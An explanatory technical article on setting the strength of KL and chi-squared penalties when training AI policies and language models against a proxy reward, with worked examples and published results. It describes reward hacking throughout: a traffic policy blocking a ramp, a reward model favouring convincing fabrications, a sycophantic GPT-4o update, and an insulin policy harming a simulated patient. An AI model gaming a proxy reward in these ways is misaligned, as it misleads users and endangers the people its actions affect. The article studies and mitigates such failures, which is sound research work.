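# Choosing regularisation strength when optimising a proxy reward without access to the true reward

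## The problem of tuning a penalty without the true reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In most applications, what the designers want is hard to write down or measure, so they train on a *proxy reward* and hope that the *true reward*, the thing they want maximised, rises with it. Sometimes the true reward falls instead. A common safeguard is a penalty that grows as the program moves away from behaviour people already trust. The designers then have to choose the penalty's weight, but they can't simply try several and keep the best, because comparing them requires the true reward.

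In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learning program controls the rest. The aim is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Small neural networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. This raises the average speed because cars on the highway far outnumber cars on the ramp and no longer have to brake for merging traffic, but the people on the ramp never arrive.

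### Policies, returns and penalties

At each time step the simulator is in some *state*, s. The program sees part of it: the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. It then picks an *action*, a, which here is an acceleration. A *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discounted return* of a policy under a reward function R is

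J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E is the average over many runs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step. At γ = 0.99, a typical value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The same terms apply to language models, where the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and there is only one step. The proxy is usually a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's ratings or comparisons of responses to predict which responses they would prefer. Training a language model against such a network is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

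The *base policy*, π₀, is the trusted one. In the traffic simulator it imitates human driving. In RLHF it is normally the language model as it stood before this stage of training. With P for the proxy reward, the usual safeguard is to look for the policy that maximises

J(π, P) − λ · D(π, π₀)

where D is a divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and λ is the penalty coefficient. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, gives the same general form. Notation varies. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the coefficient as 1/β, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.

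The formula leaves three choices open: which divergence to use, what it compares, and the value of λ. Most RLHF systems use KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Either divergence can compare the actions the two policies would take in a given state or the share of time they spend in each state. For example, a human driver may well pause on a ramp, but hardly any human driver spends the whole journey there.

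The traffic results in *Correlated Proxies* show how much λ matters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused this simulator and tried 13 values of λ for a KL penalty on actions, with five training runs for each. Some of their median true returns, in thousands, are below. Higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 |
| λ = 0.00005 | −49.99 |
| λ = 0.0001 | −45.72 |
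| λ = 0.00025 | −1.33 |
| λ = 0.001 | −1.73 |
| λ = 0.01 | −2.11 |
| Base policy (imitated human driving) | −2.28 |

Between λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.00025, the outcome changes from a blocked ramp to traffic that flows better than it does with human drivers. Above the best value, performance declines gradually, and a penalty 40 times too large loses most of the improvement but does no harm. A designer can always avoid a failure like the blocked ramp by making λ very large, which returns the base policy. The difficulty is choosing a λ small enough to benefit from the proxy but large enough to prevent that failure.

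### What counts as a proxy, and what counts as hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues set two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. The definition should exclude reward functions that nobody would have mistaken for a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that function lowers the true reward because the goal itself is wrong, which isn't reward hacking. The definition should also specify how low the true return has to fall, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one. They use the base policy to meet both requirements.

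Take the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by the discounted share of time it spends on them, and write T for the true reward. P is an *r-correlated proxy* if, for some r greater than zero,

E₀[ (P(s, a) − J(π₀, P)) / σ × (T(s, a) − J(π₀, T)) / σ_T ] = r

Here E₀ is the average over those visits, and σ and σ_T are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward over the same visits. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy π that has trained on such a proxy ends up with

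J(π, T) < J(π₀, T)

that is, with less true return than the base policy earns. The proxy is *hackable* if some policy with the highest possible proxy return falls below that line.

The reason for measuring correlation under the base policy is that designers tend to choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a quantity that follows the goal there. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, and Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear correlation between the two when they sampled from their base policy. The definition does not limit how badly the proxy may go wrong in situations the base policy never reaches. Earlier definitions were stricter and fitted real cases poorly. Work on robust decision-making had assumed that the proxy and true reward differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, an assumption that fails when a car stays parked permanently. In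 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that could be optimised without ever lowering the true reward, and found that essentially only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify.

Learned rewards fit the definition too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on base-policy samples is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. They expect something similar from reward models trained on comparisons, provided the models predict well on new outputs from the base policy. The guarantee covers only the kind of output that people rated.

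The value of r depends on the base policy as well as the proxy, so it can change when the policy's behaviour changes. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between speed and commute time under two policies saved during their own training runs, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point of highest proxy reward. Of the proxies they tested, only this traffic proxy had a negative correlation. They correlated totals over whole runs, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues correlated single steps, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, any reported value of r should specify the policy under which it was measured.

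The threshold is practical because a designer whose trained policy does worse than the base policy would have been better off using the base policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly argue against comparing results with the best achievable return, since a result can fall well short of the optimum and still be an improvement. Their baseline is the value obtained when no agent is deployed, which differs slightly from the value of using another policy instead. They also point out that falling below the baseline does not by itself show that a failure is severe, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it too.

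The base-policy threshold is also weak when the base policy is poor, because a trained policy can visibly exploit the proxy and still meet the threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts the definition, describes it as less strict than Skalse's. "No reward hacking" is therefore a minimum requirement when choosing λ, and the designer would still want the value with the highest true return among those that meet it.

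### Why ordinary tuning fails

Engineers normally set a number like λ by trial. They train once for each candidate value, score the finished models on data they have kept aside, and take the winner. This works when the score measures the goal. When the score is the proxy return, anyone can name the winner in advance. Suppose λ₁ is smaller than λ₂ and training finds the exact optimum for each, with proxy returns J₁ and J₂ and divergences D₁ and D₂. By its own objective, each optimum is at least as good as the other:

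J₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁D₂

J₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so the policy with the weaker penalty has moved at least as far from the base. The first line then gives J₁ ≥ J₂. Choosing λ by proxy return therefore drives it towards zero, which in the traffic simulator produces the parked car. Real training runs are noisy and stop short of the optimum, so a measured curve may have bumps, but there is no reason to expect them to correspond to the true reward. Scoring each policy by its full penalised objective does not help, since that score also never increases as λ rises.

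Scoring the models on fresh data does not help either. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, which testing on held-out data reveals. A model that over-optimises earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress towards the goal. In a typical RLHF run, the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

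*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against a judge, another language model that grades responses. The training runs used KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Over part of that range, the policies earned high scores from the judge used in training. A stronger judge, not used in training, found similar reward hacking at every setting. The training score therefore did not identify a good coefficient, or indicate that the grid might not contain one.

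Companies check more than the training reward before they release a model, but the other measures can miss the same problems. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but no evaluation measured flattery.

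The remaining option is to select by the true return. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or epidemic policy people may observe it only occasionally, or never. In medicine it may require a physician to review each document. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calls selection by the true return "infeasible in practice" when the true reward is unknown during training. That is right for a designer with no access at all, but a designer who can't obtain enough true rewards for training may still obtain enough to choose between policies, because choosing requires far fewer. Each of Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic runs consisted of 250 rounds of 40,000 time steps, and so required ten million rewards. Telling a handful of finished policies apart might take a few dozen expert judgements.

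### Four degrees of access to the true reward

Every method for choosing λ requires one of four levels of access to the true reward, and a method that works well at one level can be useless to someone with less access.

In the hardest case, the designer has no access to the true reward, only the proxy, the base policy and some assumptions. They can compute the proxy's standard deviation σ by scoring samples from the base policy, but they have to assume the proxy's correlation r with the true reward. Liu and colleagues work in this setting. They treat every reward function with the assumed correlation as a candidate for the true one and train against the worst of them. Formulas that calculate λ from r and σ can also use an assumed r. A designer who has a second proxy can keep it out of training and use it only for checking, which also requires no true labels.

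The designer can estimate r by labelling samples from the base policy. A hospital, for example, could have physicians grade a few hundred notes written by its current model. But these labels cover the outputs on which the proxy is most likely to be sound, and Dandapanthula and colleagues give a simple model of what they miss. In this model, there is one good output and a set of bad ones, and the judge wrongly scores the bad ones higher. Suppose the base policy produces a bad output once in a thousand tries. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs then has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, and so of finding no disagreement between the judge and the truth. A policy that trains hard enough against the judge will produce almost nothing but bad outputs. The correlation under the base policy is −1 here, so the judge does not qualify as a proxy by the definition above, but a reviewer who saw no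 bad outputs could not tell.

Labels on a few samples from trained policies cover the behaviour where the errors occur. Seeing one simulated run in which a car sits on the ramp the entire time would be enough to rule out the coefficient that produced it. However, the policies must first be trained and then run somewhere, which is a minor problem for text but a serious one for real cars or insulin pumps. A few labels would easily separate a return of −45.72 from one of −1.33, but they might well fail to separate −1.33 from −1.52, the return for the next coefficient in the same traffic experiment.

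Full access to the true reward exists mainly in simulators. The traffic simulator can compute every commute time, so Laidlaw and colleagues could train a policy directly on the true reward as a ceiling for comparison, and it reached −0.93. For language models, researchers imitate full access with a *gold reward model*, a larger or better reward model that stands in for human judgement because asking people during training is too expensive. In the best-known setup, which Lambert describes, a gold model with 6 billion parameters labels the data used to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues left the ceiling out of their language-model experiment because they found that, given enough optimisation, a policy could hack the gold model too.

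## What the coefficient does, and how KL and chi-squared penalties differ

When a task has only one step, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has an exact formula. Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The objective is

Σ π(y) P(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

with both sums running over all possible responses. Moving the proxy reward inside the logarithm turns this into

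−λ Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(P(y)/λ) ) ]

The quantities π₀(y) · exp(P(y)/λ) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y)/λ) / Z

The objective now equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's proxy reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this as the reference policy tilted by the reward. A large λ tilts it slightly, and a small λ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. The formula also applies when a model writes one token (word fragment) at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that the token-by-token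 penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response if there is no discounting.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives an evasive answer with probability 0.600, a helpful answer with probability 0.399 and a convincing fabrication with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −4. The reward model is therefore right about 999 outputs in 1,000, and its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is 0.90. The formula gives these policies:

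| λ | Evasive | Helpful | Fabricated | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.684 | 0.021 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.746 | 0.102 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.651 | 2.29 | −2.28 |

The proxy return rises with each row of the table. The true return is highest at λ ≈ 0.82 and falls below the base policy's at about 0.52, so reducing λ by 40% from its best value would lead to reward hacking.

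The margin is so thin because a low base probability gives little protection against an exponential tilt. The fabrication becomes more common than the helpful answer when its advantage from the tilt, exp(2/λ), exceeds 399, the ratio of their base probabilities. This happens when λ falls below 2/log 399, or 0.33. If the fabrication were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the crossover would fall only to 0.155.

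As 1/λ increases, the true return changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward on the current policy's own outputs. This covariance is 0.23 at the base policy, so a little optimisation helps. It falls as the fabrication becomes more common, and the true return peaks when it reaches zero, at λ ≈ 0.82, before turning negative. With many prompts, the rate is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model could therefore have a high overall r because it gives higher scores on easy prompts, and still rank the responses to each prompt badly.

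If the covariance is negative at the start, optimisation can do harm from the first step. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact calculation with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Under a scoring rule that overrates the two rarest outputs, the true return rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40 at λ = 0.05, the weakest penalty Wahi tried. A second rule scores four of the outputs almost exactly right but gives 0.9 to the most common one, whose true reward is 0. Under this rule, the true return only falls, to 0.28 at λ = 1, 0.20 at λ = 0.2 and 0.09 at λ = 0.05, so no coefficient improves on the base policy.

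This second rule has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward under the base policy, so it is not a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A designer could still adopt it by mistake, since it is accurate on most kinds of output. But half of the base policy's outputs show the error, so a reviewer who graded a dozen of them would almost certainly notice it. The fabrication in the first example is much harder to find.

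### Coefficients depend on the units of the reward

The proxy enters the formula only as P/λ, so multiplying every proxy reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect because it cancels in Z. If the reward model in the worked example produced 0, 10 and 30, λ = 0.8 would give a policy that fabricates almost every time, with a true return of −4. Raising λ to 8 would bring the true return back to 0.60.

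Reward models have no standard scale. A model trained on comparisons learns the differences in reward between responses, and the size of those differences depends on how consistent the labels were. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. This left their proxies miscalibrated, and they had to rescale the outputs before comparing proxies. A coefficient from someone else's training run therefore means little unless you also know the spread of the rewards in that run.

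The obvious remedy is to measure λ in units of σ, the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their plots. They list σ as 0.0002 in their traffic simulator and 0.08 in their pandemic simulator, so the same λ of 0.0002 is one σ in the first and 1/400 of σ in the second.

Dividing by σ removes the arbitrary units, but the best coefficient still varies between proxies. In the worked example, the best value is about 1.7σ and reward hacking begins at about 1.0σ. For Wahi's rule that overrates rare outputs, the best value is about 0.5σ and hacking begins at about 0.12σ. The two proxies have nearly the same correlation with the true reward, 0.90 and 0.93. They differ in how bad the overrated outputs are and how much the proxy overrates them, neither of which can be determined from r or σ.

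### Early stopping and the location of the peak

The best-known gold-model experiment, mentioned earlier, is the work of Gao and colleagues. They tracked the gold score as a policy moved away from its starting point and fitted simple curves to it. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, the curve for reinforcement learning was

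R(d) = d (a − b log d)

They also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its curve was

R(d) = d (a − b d)

The numbers a and b vary with the method and the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = a/b. Between these two points, d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows by a factor of about 7.4. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

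Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, which puts the peak at a higher KL divergence. However, fitting a and b for a new reward model requires gold scores, so a designer without them can't use the curves to decide when to stop. A more useful finding may be that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence when trained on the same reward model. If that holds generally, a team could find the stopping point with a small policy and reuse it for a large one, but the evidence covers only two policy sizes.

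Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. Penalised runs levelled off earlier on the same curve, much as if training had been stopped early. At a given distance, they had higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), already discourages large changes from one update to the next, so even the runs without a KL penalty were partly constrained.

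In theory, this equivalence holds for an idealised training process that raises or lowers each response's log-probability at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current average. After time t, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(t · P(y)), which is the KL solution with λ = 1/t, so training for longer is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If real training behaved this way, tuning λ would amount to choosing when to stop, and a designer could save the policy at intervals during a single run instead of training once for every coefficient.

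### Resetting the reference policy

Real training does not always behave like this. A *reference reset* replaces the reference policy with the current one partway through training, so that the penalty starts again from zero. Suppose each stage reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the base probabilities by exp(P/λ), the second multiplies the result by exp(P/λ) again, and after k stages the policy is

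π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k · P(y)/λ )

This is the optimum for a single stage with the weaker penalty λ/k. In the worked example, five stages at λ = 4 produce the same policy as one stage at λ = 0.8.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this prediction on summarising Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They compared a run with a coefficient of 0.06 and no resets to a run with a coefficient of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps. The second run should match the first after five resets. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed coefficient they tried did as well. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient in steps, to λ/2, λ/3 and so on, did better than a fixed coefficient but worse than resets.

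The table shows how often the gold model preferred each trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Trained model | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

So two procedures with the same optimum and nearly the same proxy return can end with quite different true returns. The path that training takes also affects the true return, so neither the coefficient nor the proxy return determines it alone. This is evidence against treating Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result as a general law.

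Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to where training settles. Late in each stage, after the proxy reward has levelled off, the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) shrinks. The policy drifts into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on its reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate on the outputs of such policies. Their proof linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, so the support for language models comes from experiments. They also acknowledge that a reward model could be both flat and wrong.

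Resets helped less on a second task, following general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. For Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the win rates were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did better than either, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. Ackermann and colleagues report that they had to tune the coefficient of this gradient penalty, just as they had to tune the KL coefficient.

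Resets add a second setting, the number of stages. In the worked example, five stages at λ = 4 give a true return of 0.60, and ten give −0.33. The penalty looks equally strong at every stage, but nothing keeps the policy close to the original base any more.

### What chi-squared penalises

The chi-squared divergence between two policies is

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) [ π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ] = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

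KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. At λ = 0.5 in the worked example, the trained policy fabricates about 102 times as often as the base policy. The logarithm of 102 is only 4.6, so the KL penalty for this change is modest. The helpful answer and the fabrication each contribute 0.47 to the KL divergence, and the evasive answer contributes −0.21, for a total of 0.73. KL therefore penalises the useful shift towards helpful answers as much as the harmful shift towards fabrication. The χ² divergence of the same policy is 10.9. It is calculated by adding 10.4 for the fabrication, 1.4 for the helpful answer and 0.04 for the evasive answer, then subtracting one.

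A χ² penalty also leads to a different optimal policy. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to the same value for every response gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · [ 1 + ( P(y) − J(π₀, P) ) / (2λ) ]

as long as none of the probabilities comes out negative. (For smaller λ, the lowest-scoring responses get probability zero and the others share the rest.) The multiplier now grows in proportion to the proxy reward instead of exponentially. In the worked example, the best χ² coefficient is about 0.2. The true return there is 0.96, compared with at most 0.60 under a KL penalty. The proxy return is 1.01, close to what the KL solution earns at λ = 0.5, where the true return is only 0.34.

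The χ² penalty also leaves a wider margin for error. Its policy does worse than the base policy only when λ falls below about 0.0084, which is 24 times smaller than the best value, compared with 1.6 times smaller for KL. With χ², the coefficient at which fabrications become as common as helpful answers is roughly proportional to the fabrication's base probability. Making the fabrication a thousand times rarer therefore lowers that coefficient a thousandfold, whereas with KL it fell by only about half.

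This example suits χ² because the reward model's only error is on a rare response. χ² has no such advantage for Wahi's rule that overrates the most common output. The formula implies that the true return changes by the covariance under the base policy divided by 2λ. That covariance is negative for this rule, so the true return should fall at any coefficient.

### The theoretical case and the heavy-tail argument

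The general argument for χ² is that, to bound how much the proxy's average error, P − T, can grow when the policy changes, a designer needs to know only the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most that standard deviation times √χ². Wahi gives a comparable limit for KL, M · √(KL/2), but M is the full range of the error over all possible outputs, so the designer must know how extreme the error can get anywhere.

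In the worked example at λ = 0.5, the average error grows by 0.71, compared with a χ² limit of 0.73 and a KL limit of 4.2. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to prove a theorem that gives a value for λ. They credit a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues with an earlier proposal, made on theoretical grounds, to replace KL with χ² in RLHF. That paper was mostly theoretical and focused on learning from preference data.

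The χ² limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the error's standard deviation. In the worked example, that standard deviation is 0.22 and comes entirely from one output in a thousand, which a small labelled sample would probably miss.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) goes further with the *heavy-tail argument* that no KL coefficient works for some proxies. Suppose a response has base probability ε and a very high proxy reward R. Raising its probability to a small value p adds p · R to the proxy return and at most about p · log(1/ε) to the KL divergence. If the proxy contains ever rarer responses whose rewards grow faster than log(1/ε), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy return with negligible KL divergence. Since p can be tiny, the true return hardly changes. For example, suppose a response has a base probability of one in a trillion and a proxy reward of 1,000.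 Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the proxy return and only 0.22 to the KL divergence, but it adds 100 million to χ².

One reply is that the conclusion depends on how errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward, even though some of the optimisation goes into increasing the noise. Their own gold scores did fall, which they attribute mainly to reward models failing on unfamiliar outputs. A second reply is that designers can cap the proxy. Capping it at 1 in the worked example removes the incentive to fabricate, but someone has to know where to set the cap. Third, a training run can only reinforce responses that it samples, and it would be unlikely ever to sample a one-in-a-trillion response from the base policy. This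 protection weakens as training makes similar responses more common.

The heavy-tail argument therefore shows what a perfect optimiser could do with an unbounded reward, not what to expect from a typical run. The case against KL doesn't depend on this argument, because the safe range of coefficients is narrow even in the worked example, where no reward exceeds 3.

χ² has practical drawbacks as well. The KL penalty on a long response is a sum over tokens, but the probability ratio is a product. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the log-ratio for the response is 9.8 and the ratio is about 17,000. A few samples can therefore dominate any estimate of χ². When they estimated it in their simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end.

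### The language-model sweep

Laidlaw and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of the two penalties in a language model. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For each penalty, they tried the same nine coefficients, with five training runs per coefficient. The base policy's true return was 16.37. The table gives the median results, with those above the base policy in bold.

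| λ | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94** | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | **16.84** | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | **16.71** | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | **16.59** | **16.81** |
| 0.08 | **16.43** | **16.52** |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

Five of the nine χ² coefficients beat the base policy, compared with two of the nine KL coefficients. The two penalties have different units, so comparing them at the same coefficient means little. The ratio of the largest successful coefficient to the smallest is a fairer comparison, because changing the units doesn't affect it. For χ² the successful coefficients run from 0.0008 to 0.08, a factor of 100. For KL they run from 0.025 to 0.08, a factor of about three. Both ranges have failures on either side, so the grid did not cut either of them short.

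The difference between the best results is much smaller, 16.94 against 16.81, and the KL runs at that setting varied more (a standard deviation of 0.27, against 0.07). For a designer who can't see the true reward, the wide range matters more than the slightly higher peak. Too strong a penalty led to a loss of at most 0.24, whereas too weak a penalty led to a loss of as much as 7.6. The small losses at the largest coefficients also show that training with a very strong penalty doesn't return exactly the base policy, although in theory it should.

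KL's narrow range may partly result from how the penalty was implemented. RLHF systems have traditionally subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss for each sampled response, λ(log ρ + 1/ρ − 1), where ρ is the ratio π/π₀. Its average over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence. But if the code differentiates the term while holding the samples fixed, the log ρ part averages out, leaving the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the base policy to the new one. That version mostly penalises making the base policy's common responses rare, and does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. Their χ² term, λ(ρ + 1/ρ − 2), keeps a part that penalises the latter. Rerunning the comparison with the penalty in the reward would show whether the implementation matters. The reset experiments raise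 a similar question, because Ackermann and colleagues also put the penalty in the loss, and resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty only for KL in its usual direction.

The sweep also covers only one proxy, one base policy and one dataset. It is evidence that a poorly chosen λ does less harm with χ² than with KL, but it gives little reason to expect a factor of 100 in general.

### How practitioners set the coefficient

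The first RLHF work on language models did not fix λ at all. As Lambert describes it, the designers chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new λ = old λ × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the policy has moved past the KL target, λ grows by up to 2% per update, and if the policy hasn't reached the target, λ shrinks. This lets λ adjust to the scale of the rewards. If the rewards in the worked example became ten times larger, a controller with a KL target of 0.22 would move λ from 0.8 to 8 and arrive at the same policy. But the developer still has to choose the target, and a target of 0.73 would lead just as reliably to the policy that fabricates 10% of the time.

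Lambert reports that most developers now use a small fixed coefficient or none, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. Open-instruct, another public codebase, uses 0.05. A small fixed coefficient is convenient, but it does not by itself rule out reward hacking. In the judge experiment described earlier, a stronger judge detected reward hacking at every coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1.

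Many developers have dropped the KL term when training on tasks with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without it, and Lambert adds GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up learning. Ackermann and colleagues report that Kimi K2 kept a KL penalty, but Lambert reports that it had none. Lambert's group tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none.

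Newer recipes often restrict a different kind of drift, between the copy of the model that generates the training data and the copy that training updates. In long tasks with many tool calls, these copies can diverge, which makes learning unstable. Developers therefore ignore updates from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This stabilises training but doesn't keep the policy near a trusted base, so it can't replace the penalty when the reward is unreliable.

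Ackermann and colleagues found that the effect of a KL penalty depended on the source of the reward. They trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either a program or a language-model judge checking the answers, and did not tune the KL coefficient for this task. With the program, the penalty reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter model's test accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made little difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). With the judge, the larger model's accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it.

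## Penalising actions, states or state-action pairs

A language model that answers a single prompt acts once, so a penalty can only compare the probabilities of its responses. When a program acts repeatedly, its actions also affect the states it visits later. The designer must therefore choose whether the penalty compares the two policies' actions, the states they visit, or their state-action pairs.

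### The three targets

The *state occupancy* of a policy π is the discounted share of time it spends in a state s:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ 1{s₀ = s} + γ · 1{s₁ = s} + γ² · 1{s₂ = s} + … ]

where 1{…} equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The *state-action occupancy* counts only the steps on which the policy is in s and takes action a:

μ(s, a) = μ(s) · π(a | s)

A policy's return is the average reward under its state-action occupancy μ, J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every reward function.

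Write μ₀ for the occupancy of the base policy and D for a divergence such as KL or χ². The penalty can then take three forms:

| Target | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Action distribution | Σ μ(s) · D( π(·\|s), π₀(·\|s) ), summed over states |
| State occupancy | D( μ(s), μ₀(s) ) |
| State-action occupancy | D( μ(s, a), μ₀(s, a) ) |

In the action-distribution penalty, μ(s) only sets the weight on each state and is never compared with μ₀(s). A policy could therefore spend nearly all its time in a state that the base policy hardly ever reaches and receive no penalty there, as long as it acted as the base policy would in that state.

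### How small changes in action add up

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test environments simulates a patient with Type 1 diabetes, and the policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin, so a policy can raise its score by giving slightly less insulin. The base policy imitates a standard dosing controller. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are close to the base policy's at any moment, but whose patient typically has glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

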